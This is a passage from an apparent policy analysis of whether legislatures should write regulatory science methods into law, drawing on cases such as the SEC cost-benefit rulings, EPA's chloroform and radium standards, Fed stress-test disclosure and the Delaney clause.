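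The committee also found fault with the standards for human health. It warned that a central estimate can mislead when the main concern is a sensitive group. Suppose 95% of the people exposed to a pollutant have a one-in-a-million chance of developing cancer from it, and the other 5% have a one-in-10,000 chance. The average risk is about six in a million, but the sensitive group's risk is about 17 times that. The bulletin's definition of an adverse effect implied one that a doctor could observe, whereas public health agencies try to limit exposure well before anyone's body stops working properly. The committee also found no scientific consensus behind the methods for handling uncertainty that OMB wanted every agency to use.

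It added that OMB had not analysed the bulletin's costs and benefits and had not shown which agencies were producing poor assessments, or why.

Agency officials disagreed about the bulletin's likely effects. Copeland reports that the head of FDA's drug centre expected it to delay warnings to doctors and the public about dangerous products. Of the 109 safety alerts that FDA issued in 2005, 92 would have counted as risk assessments under the bulletin. But a Defense Department representative thought better assessments would justify any extra cost, and EPA's science adviser said the agency already came close to meeting the requirements.

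OMB withdrew the draft in September 2007 and issued a memorandum restating general principles from 1995. This was close to the National Research Council's recommendation that OMB set goals and principles and that agencies write the technical guidance. The Council also wanted outside experts to review that guidance, and agencies that deal with similar hazards to write it together. Copeland warned that a principle such as using the best available methods could be harmless or could be used to stop new rules, depending on how OMB applied it.

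The bulletin was in some ways much weaker than a statute. It applied only "to the extent appropriate", agency heads could waive it for a compelling reason, and nobody could enforce it in court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the lack of court enforcement a significant weakness, and two members of Congress wanted to delete the words "to the extent appropriate". Court enforcement and that deletion would have made the bulletin work much more like a statute, and its errors would have been harder to avoid. OMB dropped the draft 20 months after publishing it. If Congress had enacted the same standards, it would have had to pass another law to remove them, and manufacturers might meanwhile have challenged FDA warnings for lacking a central estimate.

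The argument from variety is strongest against laws that cover the whole government and weak against a law about one kind of hazard. The tenfold factor for children, for example, does not affect how anyone assesses a dam.

### Lawsuits over analysis

Financial regulation provides the main evidence that a few words about analysis in a statute can lead to years of litigation. A 1996 law requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to consider whether its rules will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation", but does not mention numbers. Coates (2015), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, describes how the federal appeals court in Washington interpreted this wording.

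The SEC adopted a rule that required many mutual funds to have more independent directors and an independent chair. It did not estimate the cost of the extra directors because it did not know how funds would comply. It also did not estimate the cost of staff for the new chairs, because it did not know how many chairs would hire any. In 2005 the court held that the SEC should have worked out a range for the first cost, and the cost to a single fund for the second. Coates objects that the court in effect turned the word "efficiency" in the statute into a duty to quantify, though neither earlier decisions on the statute nor its legislative history supported this. The SEC quickly added the figures and readopted the rule. The court struck it down again in 2006, this time because the SEC had relied on material outside the public record.

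Coates counts six similar defeats for the SEC in the seven years after the 2005 decision. One was the 2011 ruling on shareholder votes, in which the court found 25 pages of economic analysis inadequate. The count overstates the effect of the 1996 wording, because it includes the 2006 decision, which concerned public comment rather than the quality of the estimates. Business interests brought all the cases, but one case challenged an exemption from an existing requirement. The court struck down the exemption, so court-enforced analysis can obstruct deregulation as well.

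Coates's larger objection is that nobody can yet produce reliable figures for major financial rules. He worked through six of them, including limits on banks' own trading and higher capital requirements. One was a 2002 US law that required companies to report on their internal financial controls. Estimates of its direct cost ranged from $400,000 to $4 million per company per year, and its benefit depended on how much fraud the reports prevented, which is hard to measure because fraud often goes undetected. British regulators calculated that another, a set of mortgage reforms, would bring a net economic gain of $9 billion, but said they were disregarding the figure because it was too unreliable.

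Coates suggests that finance is harder to analyse than most subjects of safety regulation. A rule requiring cars to have a better rear view has fairly direct effects on costs and accidents. A bank rule can affect lending, house prices and growth, and its value may depend on how governments respond to the next crisis. Banks and investors also change their behavior, so relationships found in old data may not last. Coates calls the resulting estimates "judgment in disguise". He thinks agencies should still use cost-benefit reasoning where they find it helpful, but courts should not review it. Cochrane (2014), who thinks the costs of most financial regulation far exceed its benefits, also doubts that a formal legal process would improve it.

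Coates supplies some evidence against his own position. British law requires the two main financial regulators to publish numerical estimates of costs and benefits, unless they explain why they cannot reasonably do so. Yet he found only one British court decision that mentioned such an analysis by the previous regulator, and the banks that brought the case lost. A statutory duty to quantify therefore does not necessarily lead to many lawsuits. The amount of litigation depends largely on how closely courts review the analyses, and a legislature can limit that review.

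The SEC cases also concerned vague wording rather than a named method. A statute that fixed a discount rate would have left the judges less to interpret than the word "efficiency" did, but litigants might still have challenged the estimates to which the SEC applied the rate.

### Methods that agencies built

Agencies have developed many of the methods that a legislature might want to fix in law. Livermore (2014), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Agency Independence*, argues that agencies took the lead in working out how to do cost-benefit analysis, and that this gave them some protection from the White House. Most accounts instead treat cost-benefit analysis as something the White House imposed on agencies to control them.

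EPA contributed most. It employed far more economists than the White House office that reviewed its rules, and it paid for outside research. One of its main concerns was the value of a statistical life, which analysts use to put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Estimates of the value of rules that reduce such risks can differ by a factor of ten, and preventing deaths accounts for most of the measured benefit of clean air. With its preferred figures, EPA could defend estimates that air-quality rules brought benefits of more than $1 trillion a year.

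Once other agencies and White House reviewers accept a method as standard, reviewers find it harder to object to an analysis that follows it. Livermore calls this a "safe harbor". Career staff do much of the technical work, so they can influence decisions under presidents of either party. If Congress had fixed a valuation method when Reagan required cost-benefit analysis in 1981, EPA's economists would have had much less room to develop valuation techniques.

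The argument also gives agencies a reason to want their methods fixed by statute, because a method protects an agency only while it stays settled, and a statute would settle it more firmly than custom does. The methods that Livermore describes did not protect EPA's staff in January 2026, when the agency's own leaders stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles.

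### Policy choices inside expert judgment

The main objection to agency discretion is that it can hide policy choices. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations*, Posner and Weyl (2015) reply to Coates that "expert judgment" is an empty standard, which regulators could use to avoid explaining themselves. They argue that a regulator who refuses to publish numbers still relies on them. If a capital requirement costs the economy $10 billion a year and a banking crisis would cost $2 trillion, a regulator who thinks the requirement worthwhile on those grounds must believe it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by at least half a percentage point. If the regulator publishes that figure, economists can test it against past crises and criticise the studies behind it.

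Posner and Weyl also think cost-benefit analysis suits finance better than environmental protection. Markets generate vast amounts of data, and most gains and losses are already measured in money, whereas EPA must put a price on illness and death. They accept that existing estimates of the benefits of capital requirements vary widely, but see this as a reason for more research.

They partly agree with Coates about the courts, however, because they doubt judges are skilled enough to assess the analysis. They would build expertise in the executive branch, with help from private consultancies, and have judges check only that regulators had used that expertise. This would make methods more open without requiring Congress or the courts to choose them.

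A related objection is that science rarely dictates a method, so an agency's expertise does not entitle it to the final choice. EPA first explained its 1997 air standards as "judgment" but shifted to "science" as the political dispute grew, which shows why critics distrust agencies' appeals to science. The Red Book accepted that risk assessment includes policy choices and proposed ways to make them visible. Agencies would publish a written assessment before major decisions, with scientific findings separated from policy assumptions. They would also choose default assumptions in advance, which makes it harder to pick one because it gives the desired answer for a particular chemical.

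Agencies can also be open about the judgments they make in individual rules. In its analysis of the rule on rear visibility in cars, the Department of Transportation found that the costs it could measure exceeded the benefits. It went ahead because many of the victims were children, and said that the usual value for a life did not capture the value of preventing their deaths. Because the department stated this judgment openly instead of building it into a model, readers can easily find it and dispute it.

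Openness does not answer Rehnquist and Gorsuch, who objected to the executive making such choices at all. The Red Book left these choices to "duly elected or appointed public officials", most of whom would in practice be appointed. A decision rule from Congress would meet much of the justices' objection. Defenders of agencies can also question whether more instructions from Congress on methods would correct the faults critics find in agencies' assessments. Fenner-Crisp and Dellarco (2016), in *Key elements for judging the quality of a risk assessment*, conclude that those faults do not generally come from a lack of guidance.

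## Intermediate designs: fixing the duty and the standard, but not the method

A legislature can require an agency to publish an analysis that meets a quality standard and to update it regularly, but let the agency choose the models and numbers. US drinking-water law sets a quality standard, and air-pollution law sets a timetable for review. Banking law requires a test whose content changes every year. EU chemicals law lets the European Commission amend the list of approved test methods.

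### The drinking-water amendments of 1996

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA first sets a health goal for each contaminant at the level where no known or expected harm occurs, with a margin of safety. It then sets an enforceable limit as close to that goal as feasible. The 1996 amendments to the act were the most extensive in a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Drinking Water Act Amendments of 1996*.

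The amended text appears in the U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations*. Where EPA's action rests on science, EPA must use "the best available, peer-reviewed science". The Act names no dose-response model, but it lists what EPA must publish about its risk estimates, as far as practicable:

- the populations that each estimate covers
- the expected risk, or a central estimate of it, for those populations
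- upper and lower estimates where appropriate
- the significant uncertainties, and studies that would help to resolve them
- the peer-reviewed studies that support or contradict the estimate, and how EPA reconciled them.

The text calls for an estimate for each specific population, which makes it less likely that a central estimate will hide a sensitive group's higher risk. This possibility was one of the objections to the White House bulletin of 2006.

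The cost-benefit provisions are more detailed. EPA must analyse the costs and benefits of each limit it considers, the effects on groups such as infants and the elderly, and any new health risk that compliance would create. It must leave out the costs of complying with other regulations, so Congress did fix part of the method. But EPA chooses how to value the benefits, for example by estimating what consumers would pay for safer water. Congress authorised $35 million a year until 2003 for studies and developing methods.

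Gilbert Omenn, who had chaired a federal commission on risk assessment, praised this approach to the House Committee on Science while a broader bill was pending. He thought the 1996 laws on drinking water and pesticides showed that Congress could agree on far-reaching changes when it dealt with one kind of exposure at a time. He said a single law covering every agency might help but could not replace careful work on each statute.

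### The chloroform case

Water companies add chlorine to kill microbes, and the chlorine produces small amounts of chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents. In 1994 EPA proposed a health goal of zero for chloroform because it had no evidence of a safe dose and assumed by default that carcinogens have none.

An EPA-sponsored expert panel later concluded that chloroform was likely to cause cancer in people at doses above a certain range, but unlikely to do so at doses below it. Chloroform appeared to cause tumours by damaging cells, which the body then rapidly replaced, rather than by damaging DNA directly. A dose too small to damage cells should therefore not cause cancer.

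EPA accepted this in March 1998. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion from the cancer evidence, with a 1,000-fold margin of safety. Lower doses can harm the liver, so it proposed a goal of 300. But in December 1998 it kept the goal at zero. EPA still described the science behind the new approach as "well founded", but wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before abandoning a long-held policy. The board could not report before Congress's November 1998 deadline.

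Chlorine and chemical manufacturers sued. The goal was not enforceable, but it could raise their costs for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. At one site, EPA had set a target of 6 parts per billion for chloroform, assuming that any dose carries some risk.

The manufacturers won in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that EPA had to act on the best evidence available when it made the rule. The court reasoned that better evidence may always arrive later, so the word "available" would mean nothing if EPA could wait. EPA also argued that it was reconsidering how much of people's exposure to chloroform comes from drinking water, which could lower the goal from 300 to 70. The court answered that this uncertainty might justify choosing 70, but not zero.

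The Science Advisory Board released a draft report supporting the new approach on the day of the oral argument, and EPA stopped defending its decision. After the ruling, EPA removed the zero goal from its regulations. It adopted a goal of 70 parts per billion in 2006.

The quality standard forced EPA to act on what it had learned about chloroform. If Congress had written the no-safe-dose assumption into the Act without exceptions, EPA would have had to keep the goal at zero whatever it learned.

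It is harder to say how much the 1996 wording contributed. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *International Fabricare Inst. v. EPA*, the same court upheld zero goals for known and probable carcinogens in 1992, before the amendments, despite evidence that low doses were less dangerous than scientists generally believed. But the facts differed, because in the chloroform case EPA had itself accepted the evidence for a safe dose, and its own proposed guidelines directed assessors to drop the default assumption when they had such evidence. The manufacturers did not challenge the default assumption itself.

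### Whether judges end up choosing the method

The main objection to quality standards is that they only move the choice of method from the agency to the courts. A phrase such as "best available science", or "state of the art" in the EU's AI Act, has no fixed meaning. If a judge has to interpret it, the legislature has given a technical decision to someone with less expertise than the agency.

Three years after the chloroform ruling, the D.C. Circuit applied the same clause again in *City of Waukesha v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2003). EPA had set limits on radioactive substances in drinking water, using its usual default assumption for carcinogens. The challengers, who included the nuclear and mining industries and a city facing high treatment costs, wanted EPA to use a different curve for bone cancer. They relied on studies of workers who painted luminous watch dials in the early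 twentieth century and swallowed radium when they sharpened their brushes with their lips.

The painters' data suggested that risk rises with the square of the dose. Under the challengers' model, cutting the dose to a tenth would cut the risk to a hundredth, rather than to a tenth as under EPA's model, so the low doses in drinking water would matter much less.

EPA replied that nobody knew how much radium the painters had swallowed, and that too few of them had received low doses for a small risk to show. The agency relied more on studies of people who survived the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a large group with better-established doses and long medical follow-up. The challengers objected that the survivors' exposure came largely from outside the body and was not limited to radium. The court upheld EPA's choice, saying it would reject a scientific model only if the model bore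 "no rational relationship" to the data.

The same clause therefore led to a safe dose for chloroform and no safe dose for radium. The judges required EPA to follow its own finding on chloroform and accepted its reasons on radium, without choosing either model themselves. This is good evidence against the objection, although it comes from only two cases in one court. Judges have sometimes been more demanding, as when they read the word "efficiency" in the SEC's statute as a duty to produce numbers.

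The two cases also suggest a different weakness, which is that a court enforcing a quality standard in this way gives agencies a reason to be vague about their findings. EPA lost the chloroform case because it had stated its finding so clearly. If it had called the evidence for a safe dose promising but incomplete, it might well have kept the zero goal.

Judges rely more on a statute's text when it is specific. The challengers in the Waukesha case also wanted EPA to count the cost of cleaning up hazardous waste sites to meet its new uranium limit. The court agreed with EPA that these cleanup costs fell under the clause excluding the costs of complying with other regulations. The judges deferred to EPA's reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright* (2024).

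Raul and Dwyer (2003), in *Regulatory Daubert*, propose that courts examine agency science more closely by applying the principles of *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that lets judges exclude unreliable expert evidence from trials. Judges would check an agency's scientific methods and procedures but would not substitute their own conclusions. Two courts had already refused to use *Daubert* in this way. Raul had an interest in the question, having filed a brief in the chloroform case for Thomas Bliley, the congressman who led the 1995 House bill on risk assessment. If courts adopted the proposal, the objection to quality standards would become much stronger, because it is hard to check a method without also choosing one.

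### Fewer duties or less review

Legislators can also decide how closely courts should review an agency's analysis. In December 1998 the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis held a workshop of lawyers and scholars on this question. Anderson, Chirba-Martin and colleagues published the workshop's report, *Regulatory Improvement Legislation*, in 2000.

The workshop examined S. 981, a bill that Senators Fred Thompson and Carl Levin had drafted for rules costing $100 million a year or more. The bill would have required a cost-benefit analysis and, for rules on health, safety or the environment, a risk assessment. Agencies would have had to identify each significant assumption, explain whether it came from science or policy, and describe reasonable alternatives that would have changed the result. But they could have chosen the assumptions themselves, and could have adopted a rule whose benefits did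 not justify its costs as long as they explained why.

The workshop report sets out two ways to stop such a law from paralysing agencies with lawsuits. Congress could impose only a few essential duties and let courts enforce them in the usual way, but scientists would have to agree on a short list. Or it could impose many duties and limit what courts may review, but lawyers would have to accept an exception to the normal rules. The drafters of S. 981 and the Clinton administration chose the second option. Under the bill, a court could strike down a rule if the agency had failed to perform a required analysis, but could consider a badly performed analysis only in deciding whether the rule as a whole was arbitrary.

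The participants disagreed about whether courts could apply this distinction. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agency analyses a rule's costs at length but covers its benefits in a few sentences about reduced pollution. A judge could call this a poor cost-benefit analysis or no cost-benefit analysis at all. Some participants expected many such lawsuits and preferred a shorter list of duties with ordinary review. They pointed out that the requirements in the drinking-water amendments were more concise.

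Others thought such cases would be rare, because agencies already risk losing in court if they ignore an important part of a problem. They expected the usual complaint to be that an analysis was superficial or slanted, and the bill would mostly keep such complaints out of court. They also feared that a shorter list would defeat the sponsors' aim of writing a fairly complete summary of good practice into law.

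The report also suggests a "superauthorization", a law that would allow every agency to use cost-benefit analysis and similar methods, even where an older statute prevents it, without requiring them to. The 1995 House bill, by contrast, would have overridden older statutes with a compulsory cost-benefit test. A superauthorization would suit a Congress that trusts agencies but thinks the old laws are too restrictive. It would not reassure legislators who suspect that agencies avoid analysis on purpose.

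In 1998, party leaders failed to agree on limits to the debate over S. 981, so it never reached a vote in the full Senate. Nobody knows whether the bill's distinction would have worked.

### Scheduled review of air-quality standards

A quality standard has little effect if an agency does not act. EPA had to confront the chloroform dispute in 1998 because Congress had set a deadline for the rule. Without a deadline, EPA could have left the old goal in place while it waited for more advice.

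In 1977 Congress required EPA to review each national air-quality standard, and the scientific criteria behind it, by the end of 1980 and at least every five years after that. A committee of seven independent advisers, including at least one physician, also reviews the science and recommends changes. The Clean Air Act does not prescribe the models EPA uses in these reviews, and EPA may leave a standard unchanged.

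EPA has usually missed the deadline. The table shows when it made its decisions on four pollutants between 1978 and 2024.

| Pollutant | Years of EPA's decisions | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14 years |
| Particles | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 10 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 1985, 1994, 2011 | 17 years |
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30 years |

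The Act imposes no automatic penalty when EPA is late, so someone has to sue to force a decision. The American Lung Association did so in the 1990s, and a court order led to the 1997 limits on particles. On lead, EPA acted after an environmental group sued in Missouri, where a large smelter operated, and a judge ordered a decision by 2008. EPA then cut the limit from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. For years, the legal limit had been ten times the level EPA chose once it completed a review.

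A judge can easily deal with a missed deadline, because it involves no dispute about science. But a court order only ensures that the agency decides, and speed can reduce the quality of the review. In 2018, to streamline the process, EPA disbanded the specialist panel that helped its advisers review the evidence on particles. It completed the ozone and particle reviews in 2020 and left both standards unchanged. In 2024, under a new president, it lowered the main annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre.

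The drinking-water law imposes a similar duty, with reviews at least every six years, but it also requires any revision to maintain or increase the protection of health. In the Waukesha case, newer methods had led EPA to conclude that some of its 1976 limits on radioactive substances protected people better than it had originally thought. The challengers argued that EPA could therefore relax those limits. The court accepted EPA's view that it had to preserve the protection the limits actually gave. Under this design, an agency can easily tighten a limit in response to new evidence but can seldom loosen one.

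### Bank stress tests

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to test whether the largest banks have enough capital to survive a severe downturn. The Act requires at least two scenarios, one of them severely adverse, and a published summary of the results. It lets the Federal Reserve decide what the scenarios contain, so they can include a sharp fall in commercial property prices one year and a rise in interest rates the next.

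The Federal Reserve also chooses the models that estimate each bank's losses in each scenario. The results help determine how much capital a bank must hold. Suppose the models predict that a bank's capital would fall from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 8%. The bank then needs a buffer of about 4 percentage points, plus an allowance for dividends. For a bank with $1 trillion of such assets, this is at least $40 billion. A change in the models that increased the predicted fall by half a percentage point would add another $5 billion.

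The Federal Reserve used to describe its stress test models only in part, and banks complained that they could not understand or predict the results. Plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit objected that the opaque models produced volatile results (Hintze 2026). That December, the Federal Reserve announced that it would change the test to improve its resilience. Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency* quotes a statement made with the October 2025 proposals that the board had committed to more transparency "in an effort to avoid litigation". Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, said she was disappointed that it had acted only after a lawsuit became inevitable (quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

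The Federal Reserve issued two proposals on October 24, 2025, summarised by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). One invited comments on the models and the board's approach to designing scenarios, and the other invited comments on the 2026 scenarios. The board published the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and explained its reasons for them. The Federal Reserve (2025) also proposed adding to its rules a process for seeking comments on material changes to the models. In December it released results from the 2025 test under both the existing and the proposed models, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025).

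The argument for publishing the model is that banks have to plan their lending and dividends years ahead, and a bank that cannot predict its capital requirement may hold more capital than it needs and lend less. Outside experts can also find mistakes in a published model.

The argument against publishing the models in full is that banks could game the test. Suppose a published model predicts losses of 6% on loans to people with credit scores below 700, and 3% on all other loans. A bank could sell its loans to people with scores of 695 and buy loans to people with scores of 705. Its predicted losses on those loans would halve, but its real risk would hardly change. In 2019 the Federal Reserve gave this danger as a reason for not disclosing its models in full. It also feared that banks would copy its models instead of developing their own, so that an error in the Fed's models could mislead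 the whole industry.

Nobody can yet say how much gaming would result from full publication, because banks did not have the full documentation before October 2025. The risk is probably greater for securities, which banks can trade quickly, than for loans that they normally keep for years. Changing the scenarios every year makes gaming harder, but less so if banks see the scenarios early enough to adjust.

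Publication also makes the method harder to change. If the Federal Reserve must ask for comments before each material change, it will respond more slowly to new dangers, even though Congress has not fixed any part of the models. The comments can have some effect. The Federal Reserve altered its severely adverse scenario for 2026 after consultation and issued the final scenarios on February 4, 2026. It also left banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027, when it may calculate new ones with models that reflect public comments, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The disclosure process was still a proposal in February 2026.

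### Test methods in EU chemicals law

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to supply safety data on the chemicals they make or import. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, set out the kinds of data required in the 2006 law but left the laboratory methods to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Companies must use the methods in a separate Commission regulation, or international methods that the Commission or the EU's chemicals agency recognises.

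The Commission can amend that regulation without new primary legislation. It drafts a change, a committee of national officials votes on it, and either the Parliament or the Council can then block it within three months. The Commission first issued the methods in 2008 and amended them in 2009 and 2010, and several times since. Many of the procedures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose members accept safety data from one another's laboratories.

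This process can still be slow. In 2009 the Commission added a test for skin irritation that uses laboratory-grown human skin instead of live rabbits. But the REACH annexes, which list the data companies must supply, still named an animal test as the standard requirement for chemicals sold in larger quantities. Companies could rely on the new test in some circumstances, but the Commission did not amend the annexes until 2016, even though neither change needed a new law. In 2023 the Commission began to list recognised international methods by reference, so it no longer has to reproduce each one in full, which should make later updates faster.

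The EU's treaties let the legislature delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law. This partly addresses Rehnquist and Gorsuch's concern, because the main policy choices must stay with elected legislators and governments. But a technical change can affect how well a law protects people. If a new test detected fewer irritant chemicals than the old one, some products would lose their warning labels without any change to the law's stated aims.

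The European Parliament's power to block an amendment is the safeguard against this, but Congress could not give itself exactly the same power. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president may veto. Congress could still let an agency update a list of methods, but it would have less control over the updates than the European Parliament has.

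## What happened when science moved past a fixed method

A method written into statute reflects what people knew at the time, and legislators may not revisit it for decades. In three well-known cases, the method stayed in force after new knowledge or technology had made it outdated: the Delaney clause on food additives, the wording on animal tests in US drug law, and the European Union's laboratory test for cars. But agencies have also kept old methods for years when they were free to change them.

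### The Delaney clause and better detection

The Delaney clause fitted the science of 1958. Scientists told Congress that they could not determine a safe dose for carcinogens and that it should therefore prohibit them all, according to *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a pesticide decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. FDA had recently allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Congressman James Delaney said this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked".

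Congress passed an almost identical clause for colour additives in 1960. The cabinet secretary responsible for FDA said the agency had no scientific basis for approving a carcinogenic colour, and promised it would return to Congress if science later provided one. Merrill, who had been FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s, recounts this promise in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (1988) and explains why it soon mattered.

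Until 1955, laboratories usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. New techniques then made the tests more than 1,000 times as sensitive. Between 1980 and 1982, FDA researchers found residues of 60 chemicals in 120 foods. They found 39 of these at levels that a laboratory would probably have missed in 1955. *The Importance of Analytical Chemistry to Food and Drug Regulation* (Hutt, 1985) reports that by 1985 chemists could detect some substances at parts per quadrillion. One part per quadrillion is 50 million times smaller than the pre-1955 limit.

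Toxicologists meanwhile tested more chemicals with more sensitive methods and identified more carcinogens. The clause therefore came to cover many more substances and far smaller risks, although Congress had not changed its wording.

Scientists also learned to estimate small cancer risks, which they could not do in 1958. In 1986 FDA used such estimates to approve two colours for drugs and cosmetics applied to the skin, although both caused cancer in animals. It put the highest plausible risk at one in 19 billion for one colour and one in nine million for the other. A federal appeals court overturned the approvals in 1987. Merrill points out that FDA's reading would have left the clause with no effect of its own. The general requirement that additives be safe already barred those with more than a trivial risk, and FDA wanted to exempt those with only a trivial risk.

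FDA had more success with a narrower reading of the clause, under which it did not apply to an additive if only an impurity in the additive caused cancer. The agency then estimated the risk from the impurity, and a court accepted this approach.

Congress had relaxed the clause in 1962 for drugs given to livestock. A farmer could use a carcinogenic drug if no residue would be found in the meat "by methods of examination prescribed or approved" by the government. The ban stayed in the statute, but FDA could choose the test. FDA calculated how much residue would pose no significant risk and required a test that could reliably detect that amount. In *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that FDA did not have to adopt a more sensitive test whenever one appeared. But if an approved test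 did reveal a residue of concern, FDA could not call it "no residue", even if the risk was tiny. FDA could largely decide when more sensitive tests would make the ban stricter, a choice it did not have for other additives.

### Pesticides and the 1996 repeal

The Delaney clause caused particular trouble for pesticides. EPA could weigh risks against benefits when setting residue limits for raw food. But if processing concentrated a residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, the law treated it as a food additive and the clause applied. EPA might accept a fungicide on fresh tomatoes but have to forbid it in tomato paste. In such cases, its policy was to refuse permission for the raw crop too.

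The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) compared this system with a uniform limit on risk. Banning every carcinogenic residue in processed food and in the matching raw crops would remove 55% of the estimated cancer risk from pesticides in the diet. A cancer risk limit of one in a million, covering each pesticide's residues on both the raw and processed forms of a crop, would remove 98% of the estimated risk and cancel only 32% of existing permissions.

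These figures do not measure the harm caused by the delay. The Council's estimates covered 28 of the 53 suspect pesticides, and they were deliberately high because they assumed that food always carried the highest legal residue. About 45% of the estimated risk came from foods with no processed form, which were outside the clause, and EPA could have tightened the residue limits on those foods under its existing powers.

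Applying the clause strictly could also increase risk. *Regulating Pesticides in Food* gives the example of two carcinogenic pesticides that protect apples equally well. Only the weaker carcinogen concentrates slightly when the apples are processed, so EPA would have to forbid it, and farmers would use more of the stronger one. The problem was worse for new products, because EPA had never used the clause to cancel an existing limit.

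In October 1988 EPA announced that it would overlook negligible risks. Opponents challenged the agency's decision to keep allowing four carcinogenic pesticides in processed foods, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against EPA in July 1992. The judges held that the clause's wording was clear and that any change was "for Congress to direct", without defending the clause as good policy.

The Supreme Court left the ruling in place in 1993. EPA officials said the decision might lead to bans on at least 32 pesticides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. Former EPA head William Reilly had warned that more harmful products might replace some of them. EPA moved slowly. GAO reported in 1994 that EPA had proposed cancelling the processed-food limits named in the case, but had not yet cancelled the matching limits for raw crops.

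Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause's scope in August 1996, 38 years after the clause became law, nine years after the National Research Council's report and four years after the ruling (Cross, 1997, *The Consequences of Consensus*). Bills to allow negligible risks had been before Congress since at least 1991. EPA's ability to work around the clause had made reform less urgent, and the ruling probably helped the bills by ending it.

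### Red No. 3

The clause still applies to colours and other food additives. In January 2025 FDA withdrew permission to use Red No. 3, a dye first approved in 1907, in food and in drugs that people swallow. Two feeding studies published together in 1987 had found thyroid tumours in male rats given large amounts.

In its order in the Federal Register (2025), FDA said it did not think these tumours indicated a danger to people. The dye appears to act by raising a hormone to which rats' thyroids are much more sensitive than human ones. Studies of female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs found no cancer. FDA estimated that the heaviest consumers took in 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, less than a hundredth of the dose that had no thyroid effect in male rats. It concluded that the dye met the ordinary standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm, but banned it anyway "as a matter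 of law". Companies must stop using it in food by January 2027 and in drugs by January 2028.

FDA's reasoning implies that the ban will prevent few cancers, if any. Food makers will have to pay to change their recipes, but they would have had much of that expense without the federal decision because California had already banned the dye in food starting in 2027.

The case also shows that an agency may be slow to enforce even an inflexible rule. FDA concluded in 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats and ended its use in cosmetics. It allowed the dye in food for another 35 years and acted only after health and consumer groups petitioned for its removal. Supporters of the clause could reasonably complain that FDA ignored it during that time.

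### Animal tests for new drugs

The wording on animal tests that Congress removed from US drug law in 2022 came from the Drug Amendments of 1962, passed after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. It referred to reports of "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" that a company would submit before testing a drug on people. Accounts of US drug law often trace the animal-testing requirement to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. That Act required companies to submit safety studies before selling a new drug, but its wording on those studies did not mention animals.

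The statute allowed FDA to make these reports a condition of human trials "within the discretion of the Secretary", but did not require it to. FDA's regulations called for studies "involving laboratory animals or in vitro" (in cells or tissue outside the body), so the agency could accept some evidence from non-animal methods before 2022. In practice, its reviewers normally expected tests in two species, one of them a rodent, as international guidelines recommended. A company that left out these tests risked a long delay.

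Congress was more specific about biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs. A 2010 law required manufacturers to submit animal studies, among other evidence, although FDA could waive the studies.

Alternatives to animal tests improved after 2010, when researchers described a chip that reproduces some functions of a human lung. In 2022 a company that makes liver chips reported that its chips had detected 87% of the drugs in its test set that were known to harm the liver, without wrongly flagging any of the safe ones. But a liver chip cannot show how a drug affects fertility, behaviour or several organs at once, so it could not have replaced animal tests altogether.

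The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, enacted in December 2022, replaced the 1962 phrase with "nonclinical tests". The new definition includes cell tests, organ chips, computer models and animal tests. The act also removed the reference to animal studies from the law on biosimilars. FDA may still ask for animal data.

Most of the practical change has come from FDA. In April 2025 it published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies. Animals can be poor models for these drugs, which are often designed to attach to human molecules. In December 2025 FDA proposed guidance that would let developers of some antibodies shorten or skip six-month studies in monkeys. A bill introduced in 2025 would have ordered FDA to replace references to animal tests in its regulations, which the agency had not yet rewritten to match the 2022 law.

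The statute's wording therefore lasted 60 years, but it probably caused only a small part of the delay. FDA took more than two years to publish its plan after Congress changed the law, and much of the plan would have been possible under the old law. The effects of the delay are also hard to estimate, since nobody knows which animal tests FDA would have given up earlier.

### The European driving cycle

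For decades the EU measured cars' emissions and fuel use in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds with the car on rollers. The urban part of the pattern dated from 1970, and regulators added a faster part in the early 1990s. The full test covered 11 kilometres in about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of 34 kilometres an hour.

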